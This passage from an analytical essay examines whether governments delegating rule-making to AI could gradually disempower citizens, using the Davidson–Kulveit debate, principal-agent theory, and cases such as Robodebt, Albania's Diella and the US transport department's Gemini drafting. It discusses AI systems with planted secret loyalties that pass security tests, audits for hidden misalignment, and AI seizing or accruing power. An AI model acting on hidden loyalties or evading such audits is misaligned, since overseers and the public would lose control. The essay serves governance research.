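where ρ is the correlation between their misses, 0 if they are independent and 1 if they are identical. With p at 0.4, this comes to 0.16 + 0.24ρ. Gorbett and colleagues had pairs of models judge whether the same claims were true. Reading the verdicts from the models' internal activity, they found an average correlation of 0.36 within a model family and 0.26 across families. In the office, those figures would let through about 25% and 22% of unwanted changes.

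The invented 36% would require a correlation of about 0.83, which is too pessimistic for models that are merely related. It may suit two reviews by one model, whose mistakes presumably overlap more. Under the formula, buying the second reviewer from another vendor doesn't help much by itself. If the office stayed within one model family but found a second reviewer that caught 70% of the changes instead of 60%, about 20% would get through, fewer than if it switched families. Gorbett and colleagues similarly found that mixing families barely changed how often two models accepted the same false claim.

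Other studies find more overlap. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) compared forecasts by models from three vendors on 568 questions and found an average error correlation of 0.77. The typical range among human forecasters is 0.1 to 0.3. The models included GPT-4o, which is now old, and forecasting errors differ from missed changes in a text, so the 0.77 figure can't be used directly in the formula. According to *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025), errors overlap more among models from the same developer and among more accurate models. More accurate models would then miss fewer changes, but a second review would add less.

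*When Does a Second Model Help?* (Song, 2026) comes closest to testing the office's situation. Song planted 150 errors in 30 pieces of code, tutorials and presentation scripts. Two separate reviews by the model that had written the material caught 42.7% of the errors, while one review by that model and one by another company's model caught 56.7%. But two reviews by the other company's model did not do significantly worse than the mixed pair, so the gain may have come from using a stronger reviewer rather than a different one. The study is small and has a single author.

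### Who gains when citizens lose

Tom Davidson, who studies the risks of advanced AI, accepts much of the argument but doubts that AI systems would end up in power. In *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*, a set of rough notes, he agrees that states could lose their reason to look after citizens whose labour they no longer need. But he asks how the few dozen people who run the leading governments and AI companies would also lose power if their AI systems did what they wanted. Those people would have truthful AI advisers to warn them and only a few rivals to coordinate with. He thinks power would more likely become concentrated in a small group of people, without anyone staging a coup. He guesses that everyone losing power despite well-aligned AI is ten times less likely than extreme power concentration or a catastrophe caused by misaligned AI.

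Jan Kulveit replied by asking whom the systems would be aligned to. If a government's AI systems serve the government as an institution, no one need hold real power, and officials will only sign what they receive. If the systems serve one person, such as a president, the republic has become a personal dictatorship, and Kulveit expects the state and its citizens would fight that.

Kulveit also doubts that formal power remains effective. Britain's tax authority, His Majesty's Revenue and Customs, descends from bodies that began collecting customs duties in about the thirteenth century. Early kings had a large say in those duties and could spend the money, while the present king has little say in how the duties are set or spent. His coauthor David Duvenaud made the same point in an interview with Robert Wiblin, asking how kings who once owned everything had become figureheads.

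The example of kings shows that an office can keep its titles and lose its power, but it gives little support to the idea that this happens quietly, or that power can pass to something that doesn't seek it. Charles I of England and Louis XVI of France were both executed after conflicts with their parliaments, and later monarchs gave up powers partly to avoid the same fate. Other people wanted the kings' power and took it.

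Davidson wasn't persuaded. He asked why the people in charge wouldn't see the problem coming and change the systems' goals, and why an AI system that served the state wouldn't pursue the state's official aims, such as protecting its people. The benefits office example suggests partial answers. The senior official who changes two sentences of the draft could change more, but she may not know which sentences matter. Official aims also conflict, so a system that balances supporting disabled people against preventing fraud is making policy even when it pursues both as intended.

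Part of this disagreement comes from the difference between influence and control. A system perfectly aligned with the legislature would still have a great deal of influence over the guidance, but the legislature would keep control. The four premises show at most that influence shifts to AI systems. Kulveit's conclusion also requires showing that the outputs will drift from what people want and that nobody with authority will notice or be able to correct them.

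Davidson argues that handing decisions to well-aligned AI could be good. People are often selfish, closed-minded and incompetent, and he compares leaving them in charge with letting a ten-year-old make big decisions. He suggests that many problems of oversight would disappear if everyone had an AI system to represent their political interests. For example, a claimant could have her system read a refusal letter and draft the appeal, which would help the many people who now face the office that refused them alone. It would help less if her system and the office's came from the same vendor and made the same mistakes about her case. The proposal also depends on someone being able to tell that a system is well aligned, and METR's reviewers did not think Anthropic's evidence was enough to rule out misalignment with confidence.

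Competition could push people to hand over decisions to AI. In an online debate about the paper, one defender imagined two rival teams of people and AI. The people in team A ask their AI to make the team as powerful as possible, while those in team B ask for the same on condition that they stay in charge. The defender predicted that team A would win and that its people would no longer be in power. A critic replied that team B's AI could compete just as hard and leave only the long-term decisions about resources to its people, which would put the team at almost no disadvantage. If nobody had yet solved alignment, team B would have to spend time on it and might fall behind. The critic saw this as a one-time delay, but the defender expected a permanent handicap.

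How much human control slows rule-making depends on which tasks people insist on doing themselves. Setting the aims of a disability allowance once a year takes little time, but reading every file adds a lasting delay to every claim. A benefits office can tolerate more delay than an army or a trading firm, though, because it has no rival trying to destroy it.

Davidson also thinks a gradual problem leaves time to respond, with the help of better AI. Kulveit has complained that people tend to pass the task of responding from one part of society to another. When he points out that people may lose economic power, they reply that the state will redistribute wealth. When he says that states may become less responsive, they count on culture and democratic institutions. Each reply is reasonable, but a falling need for people could weaken all of these safeguards at once.

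Davidson constructed a version of the argument and found it more convincing than he had expected. In his version, around twenty leading AI companies compete in several parts of the world, and people benefit from using systems that are slightly misaligned but don't seek power. They adopt beliefs that justify what they are already doing, come to prefer AI systems that play down the danger, and treat warnings as attacks on their status. This requires mild misalignment to persist for years. Davidson considers that unstable, because millions of AI systems would be working on alignment during that time and would probably either solve it or turn out to be misaligned enough to sabotage the work.

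### Resistance and reversal

In *Why do we need social singularity?*, the philosopher Petr Jedlička (2026) objects that people are too passive in these scenarios. He argues that Kulveit and colleagues describe feedback that makes the danger worse but leave out feedback that would slow it. English textile workers smashed machines in 1811 and 1812, farm workers destroyed threshing machines in the early 1830s, and American screenwriters went on strike in 2023 and demanded rules on the use of AI. Jedlička notes that the people whom AI displaces are now often skilled professionals, who may be better placed to organise than earlier workers were.

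Jedlička also doubts that the loss would be global. The European Union regulates AI more strictly than the United States, and China's Communist Party tightly controls how companies deploy it. AI is therefore likely to spread at different speeds and in different ways across countries. That would make reversal easier, because a country that regretted its choices could study one that had kept human officials, or hire from it.

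The argument leaves out resistance, which is a serious omission, but some kinds of delegation are much easier to resist than others. British students forced the withdrawal of the exam grading formula in 2020 because the whole year group received its grades at once and could compare them with what their teachers had predicted. There is no similar occasion for protest when the walking distance used to decide eligibility shrinks by a few metres a year. The people affected are scattered, often ill, and unlikely to know that they would have qualified five years earlier.

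Strikes are also limited because they depend on employers needing the strikers, and Kulveit and colleagues expect that need to weaken. Jedlička points out that they also assume security services equipped with AI would hold off a revolution. That may be true in a state that has already automated much of its police, but it doesn't explain why people would let the state automate that much. Jedlička concedes that the direct effects of machine-breaking were often short-lived.

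One of the neglected social mechanisms Jedlička himself lists supports the fourth premise. He describes how early choices become hard to undo once organisations have sunk money into them, built routines around them and coordinated with others who made the same choice. His example is the British parliament's 1846 settlement of a conflict between railway companies over track gauge, a contingent political decision that fixed the standard for the industry. A benefits office that has connected its AI system to hospitals, tax records and the appeals tribunal would find the system similarly hard to remove, though nobody designed it to be.

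If Jedlička is right about conflict, influence is most likely to build up unopposed where each change is small and the people affected don't know one another. This is true of welfare guidance and tax rulings, but not of mass layoffs.

### When monitoring a delegate works

Legislatures delegated rule-making long before AI, and political scientists have asked when this amounts to surrender. The political scientist Mathew McCubbins, in *Abdication or Delegation?*, studied how the United States Congress leaves federal agencies to fill in the details of its laws. He argues that a principal loses out when three conditions hold together:

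- The delegate can act without getting consent first, so the principal can only respond afterwards.
- The delegate's interests conflict with the principal's.
- The principal has no effective check on what the delegate does.

Delegation can succeed if the principal can tell helpful actions from harmful ones, or if the delegate has an incentive to consider the principal's welfare. Members of Congress can oversee agencies without understanding every technical detail. They can actively look for trouble, which McCubbins compares to a police patrol, or wait for affected groups to complain, which he compares to a fire alarm. American law supports the second method by requiring agencies to announce a new policy in advance, accept comments on it and connect their decision to the evidence.

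A legislature that always accepts its experts' proposals may still be in control, because experts who know what it will reject may propose only what it would accept. In *Who Controls?*, Lupia and McCubbins (1994) disputed the view of many scholars that such acceptance was a sign of lost control.

An AI system changes the second condition. Human officials protect their budgets and careers, and they may hope for a job in the industry they regulate. *Intelligent AI Delegation* (2026) observes that most present AI agents arguably have no hidden agenda of this kind, though that could change once they act for many different people and other AI agents. In that respect the office's system may be a safer delegate than an official, even if the vendor has interests of its own.

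A delegate can depart from a principal's wishes without being selfish. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) applies the classic economic theory of delegation, which counts three costs: what the principal spends on monitoring, what the delegate spends on guarantees of good conduct, and the losses that remain after both. With AI, losses remain partly because nobody can specify an objective completely, and partly because the system acts on information that the principal never sees and might have rejected. Incentives are also harder to provide. An official will consider what Congress wants if she knows it can cut her agency's budget, but an AI system has no budget or career to protect, so its principal has to rely on monitoring and built-in limits.

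Monitoring could become easier in some ways. An auditor could have the system decide thousands of old files again, with one fact changed in each. This kind of direct checking, or "police patrol", would be more thorough than any ministry could have afforded before. "Fire alarms", which rely on complaints, are less promising because people have to know they have lost something before they complain. It would help to publish each change to the guidance in plain language, with the number of past claimants who would have lost the allowance under it.

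These methods could still fail if the delegate became far more capable than its principal. Rost (2026), in *Cognitive Comparability and the Limits of Governance*, argues that legislatures can safely delegate to central banks and courts because they can monitor them, assess their work and take the power back. A superintelligent delegate, however, could understand its principal far better than the principal understood it. Rost adds that checks that usually fail separately would begin to fail together, because they all depend on people being able to judge what the delegate is doing.

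A benefits office's checks can stop being independent long before superintelligence exists, if one vendor's model drafts the decisions, does both reviews and the audit, and writes the claimant's appeal letter. AI in late 2026 can meet McCubbins's conditions for successful delegation in routine claims, where an auditor can check the facts of a file. It is further from meeting them when it drafts guidance on what "substantial difficulty" should mean, because nobody can check that guidance against facts in the same way.

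Law can make reversal the default by placing the burden of proof on those who want to keep a change. McCubbins contrasts two American statutes. A company must prove that a new drug is safe and effective before selling it, and few new drugs reach the market. For industrial chemicals, the 1976 law placed the burden on the regulator, which, apart from imminent dangers, had been unable to regulate any of some 50,000 chemicals when McCubbins wrote. A legislature could make AI-drafted guidance lapse after two years unless officials showed that each change served the statute. McCubbins describes similar "sunset" clauses, under which an agency loses its authority unless the legislature renews it. The threat to let guidance lapse would not be credible, though, if nobody left in the office could do the work without the AI system.

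### The premise about reversal

The argument therefore depends most on the fourth premise. If the office could easily take back any step it had delegated, the system would have influence only as long as people allowed it. Davidson's people in formal control could take the step back when they disliked the results, Jedlička's protesters could demand that they did, and an auditor's findings would lead to a change. If the office can't take the steps back, all three objections are much weaker, even if everyone involved knows what has gone wrong.

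The sources also offer the least evidence for this premise. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* treats the transfer of authority, the erosion of people's agency and the loss of any realistic way to restore it as separate stages, and requires a separate argument for each transition.

A rough calculation, again with invented figures, suggests how quickly delegation could become harder to reverse. Suppose 100 officers can judge a full sixty-page file, 12% of those remaining leave each year, and the office doesn't replace them. After ten years 28 are left, and after twenty years 8. If the office then starts rebuilding, with each officer training one recruit a year while people continue to leave at the same rate, getting back to 100 officers takes three years if it starts after ten years and five if it starts after twenty. Rebuilding would be slow and expensive, and the system would have to go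 on deciding claims in the meantime, but the loss would be far from irreversible.

Taking decisions back from an AI system becomes much harder once no experienced officers remain to train new ones, or once the guidance has changed so much that the old officers' experience no longer applies. An office could guard against both by giving officers a random sample of full files each month to decide without seeing the system's output. This would keep the officers in practice and show managers where the system's interpretation had moved away from the officers'. But the office would pay for those decisions twice, so a manager under pressure to cut costs would be tempted to end the exercise.

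## What public bodies have delegated so far, and with what results

The accumulation argument rests on premises about convenience, influence, feedback and reversal, and governments have handed enough work to software to test parts of it against real examples. Most of the evidence concerns programs that score or sort individual cases, because public bodies have years of experience with those and almost none with programs that draft rules.

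### Drafting rules

The United Arab Emirates (UAE) has the most ambitious plan. In 2025 its Cabinet approved a new office that would use AI to map all national legislation, track the daily effects of laws on people and the economy, and suggest amendments (Middle East AI News, *UAE Cabinet approves first-of-its-kind AI regulatory ecosystem*). Officials projected that the system could speed up law-making by as much as 70%, according to the law firm Akin's *UAE Set to Use AI to Write Laws*. If one system both measured a law's effects and proposed amendments, its definition of an effect would carry over into the new text, which is the kind of feedback expected under the accumulation argument.

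So far there is little to test. In January 2026 the UAE government presented a white paper at Davos. The Cabinet's secretariat developed it with the AI company Presight and the consultancy PwC, according to Middle East AI News' *UAE unveils regulatory intelligence ecosystem whitepaper*. Pinsent Masons' *UAE explores AI-assisted law making and ‘dynamic’ regulatory regime* treats the paper as a vision and cites a lawyer who expects rules to change more often if the government realises it. Al Amir's *Mohammed bin Rashid unveils AI Cabinet adviser as new government season begins* reported that the government launched an AI adviser to the Cabinet in September. But on 20 November the Cabinet's secretary-general said the government was still developing its legislative system, according to Al Bayan's *مريم الحمادي* (2026).

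In December the UAE also set a legal limit on how federal bodies use AI. Emirates 24|7's *UAE issues federal decree-law regulating use of AI in government entities* (2026) reports that a new decree-law requires people to review decisions, recommendations and procedures that AI generates. The law does not let AI systems take over the decision-making powers of government authorities, according to The National's *UAE issues new rules for AI use in federal government* (2026). This protects formal authority, but whether it protects anything more depends on how much time reviewers get. If a process that used to take ten months takes three, reviewers will have to read faster or skip some of the material.

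The UAE case supports the premise about convenience, since speed is a large part of the appeal. It provides no evidence yet about influence or feedback, because nobody has published a law that identifies which parts AI contributed. The UAE also hasn't delegated anything that it could later take back.

The US Department of Transportation had a narrower plan and wanted to move faster. In December 2025 it showed more than 100 employees how its version of Google's Gemini model could write regulations, according to records and interviews that the investigative newsroom ProPublica published the next month. One attendee recalled hearing that Gemini could do 80% to 90% of the work. The department's general counsel, Gregory Zerzan, said "We want good enough," according to notes of a meeting. He said a draft should take no more than 20 minutes, and he wanted rules ready for White House review within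 30 days of the original idea.

The 80% to 90% figure is a poor measure of influence over the rules. At the demonstration, the presenter took a topic from the audience and had Gemini draft a notice. It looked like a proposed rule, but one employee recalled that it lacked the text that would enter the federal code. A system could write nine-tenths of such a document, most of it background, and leave the substance of the rule to staff. Or it could supply only one number, such as a minimum braking distance, and still determine part of what the rule requires if nobody checks it.

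A bigger worry is who is left to check the AI's work. The department had a net loss of nearly 4,000 of its 57,000 employees, including more than 100 lawyers, after President Trump returned to office. The administration was cutting the federal workforce generally, so these losses are not evidence that AI erodes expertise. But they complicate the premise about reversal, which assumes that an institution loses its skills after it delegates, because the department was already losing the people who could take the work back.

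By January the department had used AI to draft one aviation rule, which was still unpublished, and no later public report identifies a rule in force that Gemini drafted. The Department of Government Efficiency, Elon Musk's cost-cutting body, had also proposed using AI to help eliminate half of all federal regulations. Notice & Comment, a blog on administrative law, observed that the flood of regulatory actions this would have produced "has yet to materialize".

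Agencies have some legal reason to delegate slowly. They have to show that they reached a rule by reasoned decision-making, and *AI's growing role in rulemaking raises new transparency questions* (Newhouse, 2026) describes mounting concern that AI will make their decisions harder to explain and defend. An agency that can't say why a draft contains a certain exception may lose in court, so even an agency that wants to move quickly has a reason to keep staff who can explain its drafts.

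The use of AI to choose which rules to reconsider may deserve closer attention than its use in drafting. *Some First Principles on Large Language Model Capabilities and Federal Rulemaking* (2026) notes that agencies are developing tools to sort public comments, and that the Treasury has reported one that identifies regulations to rescind and also drafts documents. Choosing which rules to reconsider is a form of agenda control, and it is harder to trace than drafting. Lawyers can challenge a bad repeal, but hardly anyone will notice if a tool never flags an outdated rule. The American evidence again supports the premise about convenience, but there is too little of it to test the other premises. The transport department has not announced that it is giving up the plan, though it could presumably still do so easily.

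### The minister who decided nothing

Albania gave its system the most senior title. In September 2025 Prime Minister Edi Rama presented Diella, an avatar of a woman in traditional dress, as a minister of state for AI who would oversee public procurement, the state's buying of goods and services. Diella had begun as a chatbot that helped citizens with paperwork. The government hoped the software would help curb corruption. EUISS (2025), the European Union's institute for security studies, reports that one in four users of public services in Albania admitted paying a bribe in the previous year.

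People went on making the decisions, and Diella, the best-known example of an AI system in public office, was a tool used by a politician. The German broadcaster DW found no evidence that Diella had a real decision-making role, and an Albanian IT specialist told DW that the system was "just a chatbot". Koha's *"Diella" speaks in the Assembly* reports that the presidential decree gives Rama responsibility for Diella, and Rama gave the avatar the floor when it addressed parliament.

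Thirty-nine opposition members of parliament asked the Constitutional Court to strike down the parts of the decrees about Diella. The court rejected the request on 8 October 2026. Its decision, printed in Epoka e Re's *Gjykata Kushtetuese rrëzon kërkesën e PD-së për ‘ministren virtuale’ Diella* (2026), holds that using a technological tool cannot create, extend, transfer or replace public powers. In its full reasons a month later, the court described Diella as an instrument for processing procurement data. Zëri's *Kushtetuesja rrëzon kërkesën për shfuqizimin e dekreteve për ministren virtuale* (2026) reports the court's reasoning that a program has no legal capacity, so the constitutional rules on who may become a minister do not apply to it. Two judges dissented and would have struck the provisions down.

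The ruling applies the instrumental view to constitutional law. The court can review whether an official is eligible for office, but Diella was not an official, so there was nobody whose eligibility it could examine. It also found that the disputed wording affected only the prime minister and set no general rule, which ruled out another ground for review, and that the members of parliament had no standing to bring a dispute about the division of powers. The judges may well have been right about the law, but their statement that a tool cannot transfer public powers concerns only who holds those powers. A system can influence how officials use them without any transfer.

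That could soon matter, because Albania now plans to delegate the work that the title had only suggested. In November 2026 Rama said that the government was ready to start building a new procurement system. The Media and Information Agency's *Modeli i ri i Prokurimit të Përqendruar* carries the speech and stresses that people will still make the decisions. Yet Rama also said that drafting technical specifications, calculating price ceilings and evaluating bids would all happen under Diella's supervision. The specification alone can settle a tender. If it requires an ambulance engine that only one dealer sells, the official who later picks the winner has little left to decide.

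EUISS had already warned of countless "micro-decisions" that would guide the government's choices without direct political oversight. These are a plausible risk of the new system, though nobody has documented them in the old one. Corruption is a more familiar risk. IntelliNews' *Agency behind Albania's AI minister faces corruption investigation* (August 2026) reported that prosecutors had accused senior officials at the agency that developed Diella of rigging tenders for a criminal group and taking kickbacks. If the accusations are true, replacing a corruptible official with software may just move the opportunity for corruption to the people who maintain the software.

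Diella gives the accumulation argument almost no support so far. The motive was partly political display, which isn't one of the reasons for delegating in that argument, and Albania hadn't really delegated anything it could take back.

### Prescribing in Utah

A pilot in Utah that began on 5 October 2026 lets an AI system from the company Nolla Health issue new acne prescriptions without a doctor's visit, according to Becker's Hospital Review. The system can choose only from a short list of topical treatments. A doctor approves every prescription for the first 100 patients and reviews decisions afterwards for the next 400. After that, doctors check a weekly sample.

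These numbers put a limit on what the reviews can detect. If reviewers see no serious mistakes among n patients, the true rate of such mistakes could still be as high as about 3/n, at the usual 95% confidence level. That is 3% after 100 patients and 0.6% after 500. Suppose one prescription in 200 is seriously wrong. The chance that the first 100 patients include no such case is

0.995¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.61

so the first stage would more likely than not miss the problem altogether. For the first 500 patients the chance falls to about 8%. For creams that rarely do lasting harm, this is probably a reasonable trade. It would be a poor one for a drug that could cause birth defects, and officials who wanted to extend the scheme to riskier medicines would need larger numbers at each stage.

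The pilot supports the premise that institutions delegate for convenience, and it shows how supervision can shrink on a schedule set in advance. Utah already allowed another company's AI to renew prescriptions for nearly 200 common medications, so the state is moving from an easier task to a harder one. But Nolla's system doesn't write the list of drugs it may prescribe, so the pilot provides no evidence about AI influence over rules. Utah hasn't reversed the delegation but could easily do so, because it still has doctors who treat acne.

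### How often people overrule the machine

From 2014, Polish job centres used a questionnaire and a scoring program to sort unemployed people into three profiles, which determined what help they could get. Staff could change a profile if they thought it was wrong, but they did so in only about 0.6% of cases, according to the Panoptykon Foundation, a civil-liberties group that studied the system. Staff had little time, and some feared that their superiors would question a change.

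Spanish police overrule their system, VioGén, somewhat more often. It scores the risk that a violent partner will attack a woman again, and the score affects how much protection she gets. A 2022 audit by the Eticas Foundation, a Spanish organisation that examines algorithms, found that officers left the automatic score unchanged in about 95% of cases. The rules let them raise the score but not lower it, so the other 5% leaves out cases where they thought it was too high.

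Neither rate shows how much the programs influenced decisions, just as the benefits officer's 97% didn't. Polish staff might have agreed with nearly every profile. The outcomes don't show the programs' influence either. The New York Times reported in 2024 that, in a Spanish review of 98 killings, 55 of the women had received a negligible or low risk score. But most women with low scores survive, and the figure can't show whether officers working without VioGén would have protected more of the women who died.

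Poland's Constitutional Tribunal held in 2018 that rules of this kind belonged in a statute. The government abolished the profiling the following year, even though officials had agreed with the program almost every time for five years. Spain has used VioGén since 2007, and its interior ministry introduced a new version in 2025. The Polish case is evidence against the premise that such delegation is hard to reverse, while the Spanish case modestly supports it, though the ministry may simply have thought the system worth keeping.

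Experiments can measure influence more directly, because the researcher controls the advice. *Human–AI Interactions in Public Sector Decision Making* (Alon-Barkat and Busuioc, 2023) reports three experiments in the Netherlands. Participants made hypothetical decisions about whether to keep teachers on, after receiving a prediction from either an algorithm or human experts, along with signs that it might be wrong. In the first experiment, with 605 participants, people were no more likely to follow the algorithm than the experts. The second, with 904, gave the same result, but people were more likely to follow either kind of advice when it matched a group stereotype.

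The 1,345 civil servants in the third study also showed no special deference to the algorithm, and this time the effect of stereotypes did not appear. Alon-Barkat and Busuioc suggest that a recent scandal had made officials more alert. The Dutch tax authority had wrongly accused thousands of parents of childcare-benefit fraud, partly on the basis of a discriminatory algorithm. This explanation is plausible, but the study didn't test it.

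People treated an algorithm's advice about as they treated an expert's, but they may defer to experts a good deal, so worries about deference could still be warranted. An office that replaces a human adviser with a program might see little change in how often its officers follow the advice. But the same program can advise every office in the country, and its mistakes would then be the same everywhere.

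The algorithm in those studies gave only a prediction, while language models also give reasons, which could make people either more critical or more trusting. Qazi, Ali and colleagues (2025) ran a trial with 44 doctors in Pakistan who had been trained to use AI. Each worked through six cases with optional advice from a language model. For half of the doctors, the advice on three cases contained deliberate errors. Doctors given sound advice scored about 85% for diagnostic accuracy, compared with 73% for the others. If the three flawed cases account for the whole difference, the bad advice lowered accuracy on those cases by about 23 percentage points.

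This design changes only the advice and keeps the cases the same, so the difference in outcomes comes close to measuring the advice's influence, which override rates do not measure. The result supports the premise that whoever carries out a step influences the outcome, even when a trained person is free to ignore the advice. The sample is small, though, and a doctor considering a written case may respond to advice differently from a benefits officer who handles forty files a day.

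### Robodebt

Australia's Robodebt scheme did serious harm with a simple calculation. Welfare payments depended on what a person earned in each fortnight. From 2015 the government compared the fortnightly income recipients had reported with their annual income from tax records, divided by 26. Suppose someone earned A$2,000 a fortnight for half the year, then lost her job and correctly reported no income for the other half while she claimed a benefit. Her annual income was A$26,000, so the calculation gave her an income of A$1,000 in every fortnight, including the 13 in which she had earned nothing. The government then told recipients like her that they owed it money, and they had to prove otherwise, sometimes with payslips that were years old.

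In 2021, the Federal Court of Australia approved a class-action settlement over Robodebt, the government's automated welfare debt scheme. The court put the unlawful debts raised against some 433,000 people at about A$1.76 billion. In July 2023, a royal commission called the scheme "crude and cruel", and neither fair nor legal.

The error was in the policy rather than the software. If clerks had divided each income by 26 by hand, the debts would have been just as wrong. If the program had only prompted an officer to ask the employer for payslips, as officers had usually done before, most of the false debts would never have gone out. Automation greatly increased the number of reviews, from about 20,000 a year to as many as 20,000 a week, because staff no longer had to look into each case. Government lawyers had advised officials in 2014 that averaging income in this way did not fit the legislation.

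Robodebt strongly supports the premise about convenience. It also shows how a method of applying a rule can replace the rule, since recipients faced a test, based on average income, that parliament had never enacted. But officials, not the program, chose that test. Nothing in the case suggests that one delegated step made the next one more influential.

The government reversed the scheme, but it took more than four years. Complaints should have worked as a "fire alarm", in McCubbins's sense, and in a way they did. From 2017, tribunal members ruled against averaging in individual cases. But the department neither appealed nor changed its practice, so each ruling helped only one person and the public heard little about them. Ministers stopped relying on averaging in November 2019, when a Federal Court test case was about to force a decision, and announced refunds the next year. The delay came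 from people who wanted to keep the scheme, not from any need to relearn a lost skill.

### Britain's benefit checks

Britain's Department for Work and Pensions used a predictive model to flag housing-benefit claims that were likely to be wrong, and council staff then reviewed them. A pilot had suggested that 64% of flagged claims would need correcting. Over the next three years the actual share was between 34% and 37%, according to figures that the campaign group Big Brother Watch obtained and the Guardian published in June 2024. About 200,000 people with legitimate claims had been checked.

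It is harder to judge whether the model performed badly than the headlines implied, because the published figures omit the error rate among claims it didn't flag. If a third of flagged claims were wrong but only one in twenty of the rest, the model was finding errors far better than chance. Officials decided how many innocent claimants to check for each error found, and they kept using the model when results came in at little more than half the rate expected from the pilot.

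Another of the department's models flags suspicious requests for advances of Universal Credit, the main benefit for people of working age. The National Audit Office, which audits government spending, noted in 2023 that the department had a limited ability to test for unfair effects. An internal analysis in February 2024 found that the model selected people unevenly by age, disability, marital status and nationality. The Public Law Project, a legal charity, obtained the analysis, and the Guardian reported it that December.

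As far as anyone knows, no official had asked for those disparities, so the software added something that wasn't in the policy. The department pointed out that a person always makes the final decision. That protects claimants from losing money because of a flag alone, but it can't correct the choice of whom to investigate. Even if caseworkers judged every flagged request perfectly, the checks would still fall more heavily on some groups, because nobody looks at the requests that aren't flagged.

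This supports the premise that whoever carries out a step has influence, in this case over how officials enforce a rule. It could also illustrate how influence reinforces itself, if the department retrained the model on the errors its own flags had uncovered, but the published material doesn't establish that it did. According to Parra-Orlandoni and colleagues, the department paused parts of its fraud detection after public criticism but kept the underlying logic. Critics had less to challenge than they did with Robodebt, because a court could find income averaging unlawful for everybody at once, whereas a model that is wrong about two in three of the claims it flags may be legal.

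### What citizens notice

Reversing a delegation often depends on public pressure, and Wuttke, Rauchfleisch and Jungherr (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence in Government*, tested what might provoke it. They recruited 1,201 people in Britain and analysed the answers of 1,198. Each person read three short descriptions of government work, on tax, welfare and bail. In some descriptions officials did the work, and in others AI did it and brought benefits such as greater efficiency. The rest also described AI and its benefits but added a paragraph on one of three drawbacks: the government would come to depend on the AI and lose its own expertise, people could not fully contest its decisions, or nobody could see how it reached them.

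When people read only about the benefits, their trust in government rose from 3.21 to 3.71 on a seven-point scale, but their feeling of losing control also rose, from 4.14 to 4.50. When they read about a drawback, trust fell below the level for human officials, and the feeling of losing control rose to about 5.4, whichever drawback they read about. When the description mentioned dependency, the share of people above the midpoint of the loss-of-control scale rose from 45% to 82%. Between 66% and 71% of those who had read about a drawback wanted the state to use less AI.

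Wuttke and colleagues call this pattern "failure by success", because early gains encourage wider use and wider use exposes the problems. The experiment supports only part of this explanation, since it measured reactions to a few paragraphs rather than to years of experience with a system. The description of human officials also had no matching paragraph about failings such as lost files or careless caseworkers, so some of the fall in trust may be what any criticism of a public service would produce.

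The study also tests how people feel when told that governments become dependent on AI, not whether governments do. In the British benefit cases, though, the figures came out only through campaigners and information requests. Until such figures come out, people may know only that their claims now go through faster, which in this experiment was enough to raise their trust.

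## Who governs under each view

A legislature that wants to fix a faulty benefits model must decide whom to restrain. On the instrumental view, it should restrain the ministers, officials and vendors who chose the model and gain from it. On the actor view, it should also limit what institutions may hand to the model and how much they may depend on it. A third approach borrows from administrative law, the rules on how public agencies use the powers that legislatures give them. It focuses on the terms under which the model was given authority to decide, more than on what the model is.

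| | Who holds power | Main danger | Remedy | What it tends to overlook |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Instrumental view** | Owners, developers and officials | A few people use AI to escape the checks on them | Rules and audits for those people; several suppliers | Changes that nobody intended |
| **Actor view** | Those people and some AI systems | Institutions depend on systems that nobody can restrain | Checks among people, state, enterprises and AI | Owners who gain from a system's power |
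| **Administrative law** | The delegating body, if its review works | An expert delegate pursues aims of its own | Limited mandates, reasons, public comment, review | Delegation that no statute or court covers |

### Leaders who no longer need helpers

On the instrumental view, Robodebt was a fairly ordinary abuse of power by officials, and the remedy was to stop them. Elections, courts, audits and competition law can stop most such abuses. The gravest danger is that a few people could use AI to free themselves from all these restraints. *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), a report by Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar for the research organisation Forethought, explains how this could happen.

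Coups have so far needed soldiers, police and officials, any of whom could refuse. When hardliners tried to take over the Soviet government in August 1991, the plot collapsed within days, partly because elite troops would not storm the Russian parliament building. A rough calculation shows why numbers matter. Suppose a plot needs 50 people, and each has an independent 5% chance of refusing in a way that wrecks it. The chance that everyone goes along is

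0.95⁵⁰ ≈ 0.08

If AI does most of the work and the plot needs only five people, the chance that none of them refuses rises to about 0.77. This calculation is simplified, because people watch what others do, so their refusals aren't independent, and some plots survive a few defections.

Davidson and his co-authors describe three ways advanced AI could remove this check. A head of state could openly replace soldiers and officials with AI systems that obey one person. The leaders of an AI company could build a secret loyalty into its systems, so that military robots pass security tests and later take part in a coup. Or a handful of people could keep the strongest systems to themselves and use them to design weapons, plan strategy and break into computers until nobody could stop them.

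AI systems could also refuse unlawful orders if their developers trained them to. But ten thousand copies of one model will tend to make the same choice. Whether an automated army refuses could therefore depend on one training decision, and anyone able to reverse that decision would control the whole army.

The proposed safeguards follow from these mechanisms. AI developers should write and enforce rules against misuse, audit their systems for secret loyalties, and share their strongest systems with several parties. Governments should set principles for their own use of AI, supervise leading developers more closely, and buy AI for critical functions from several independent suppliers.

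Buying from several suppliers looks like the most reliable of these, because it doesn't depend on anyone finding the hidden loyalty. If three companies each supply a third of an army's systems, a conspirator at one of them controls a third of the force and faces the rest. Independence is also more plausible here than it was for reviewers' mistakes, since rival companies are unlikely to share a conspirator, though they could share a compromised coding model. Audits are weaker. METR's reviewers already doubted Anthropic's methods for detecting hidden misalignment, and a secret loyalty is similar except that somebody planted it. The auditors may also work for the person they are supposed to catch.

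An attempt by people to seize power using AI makes a seizure by AI easier, a risk that a purely instrumental view would leave out. A plotter who removes human staff also removes the people who could have monitored the AI systems. If those systems turned out to have aims of their own, they would be unusually well placed to act on them.

The instrumental view has the most trouble with changes that no one planned. Nobody at the benefits office decided to cut the qualifying walking distance from 200 metres to 120, so an investigator looking for the person responsible would find a series of people who each approved a small change. Even if Davidson is right that such drift would leave a few people in charge, a legislature still needs a way to stop the distance from shrinking.

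### Three parties to restrain a fourth

Parra-Orlandoni and colleagues start from a society in which people, the state and enterprises limit one another, and add AI as a fourth party. Each of the other three can restrain it. People can refuse to adopt a system, or organise a whole trade against its use. The state can ban a system, nationalise it, restrict its export or require a kill switch. Enterprises decide what to build, which data to train it on and how much of its capability to make available.

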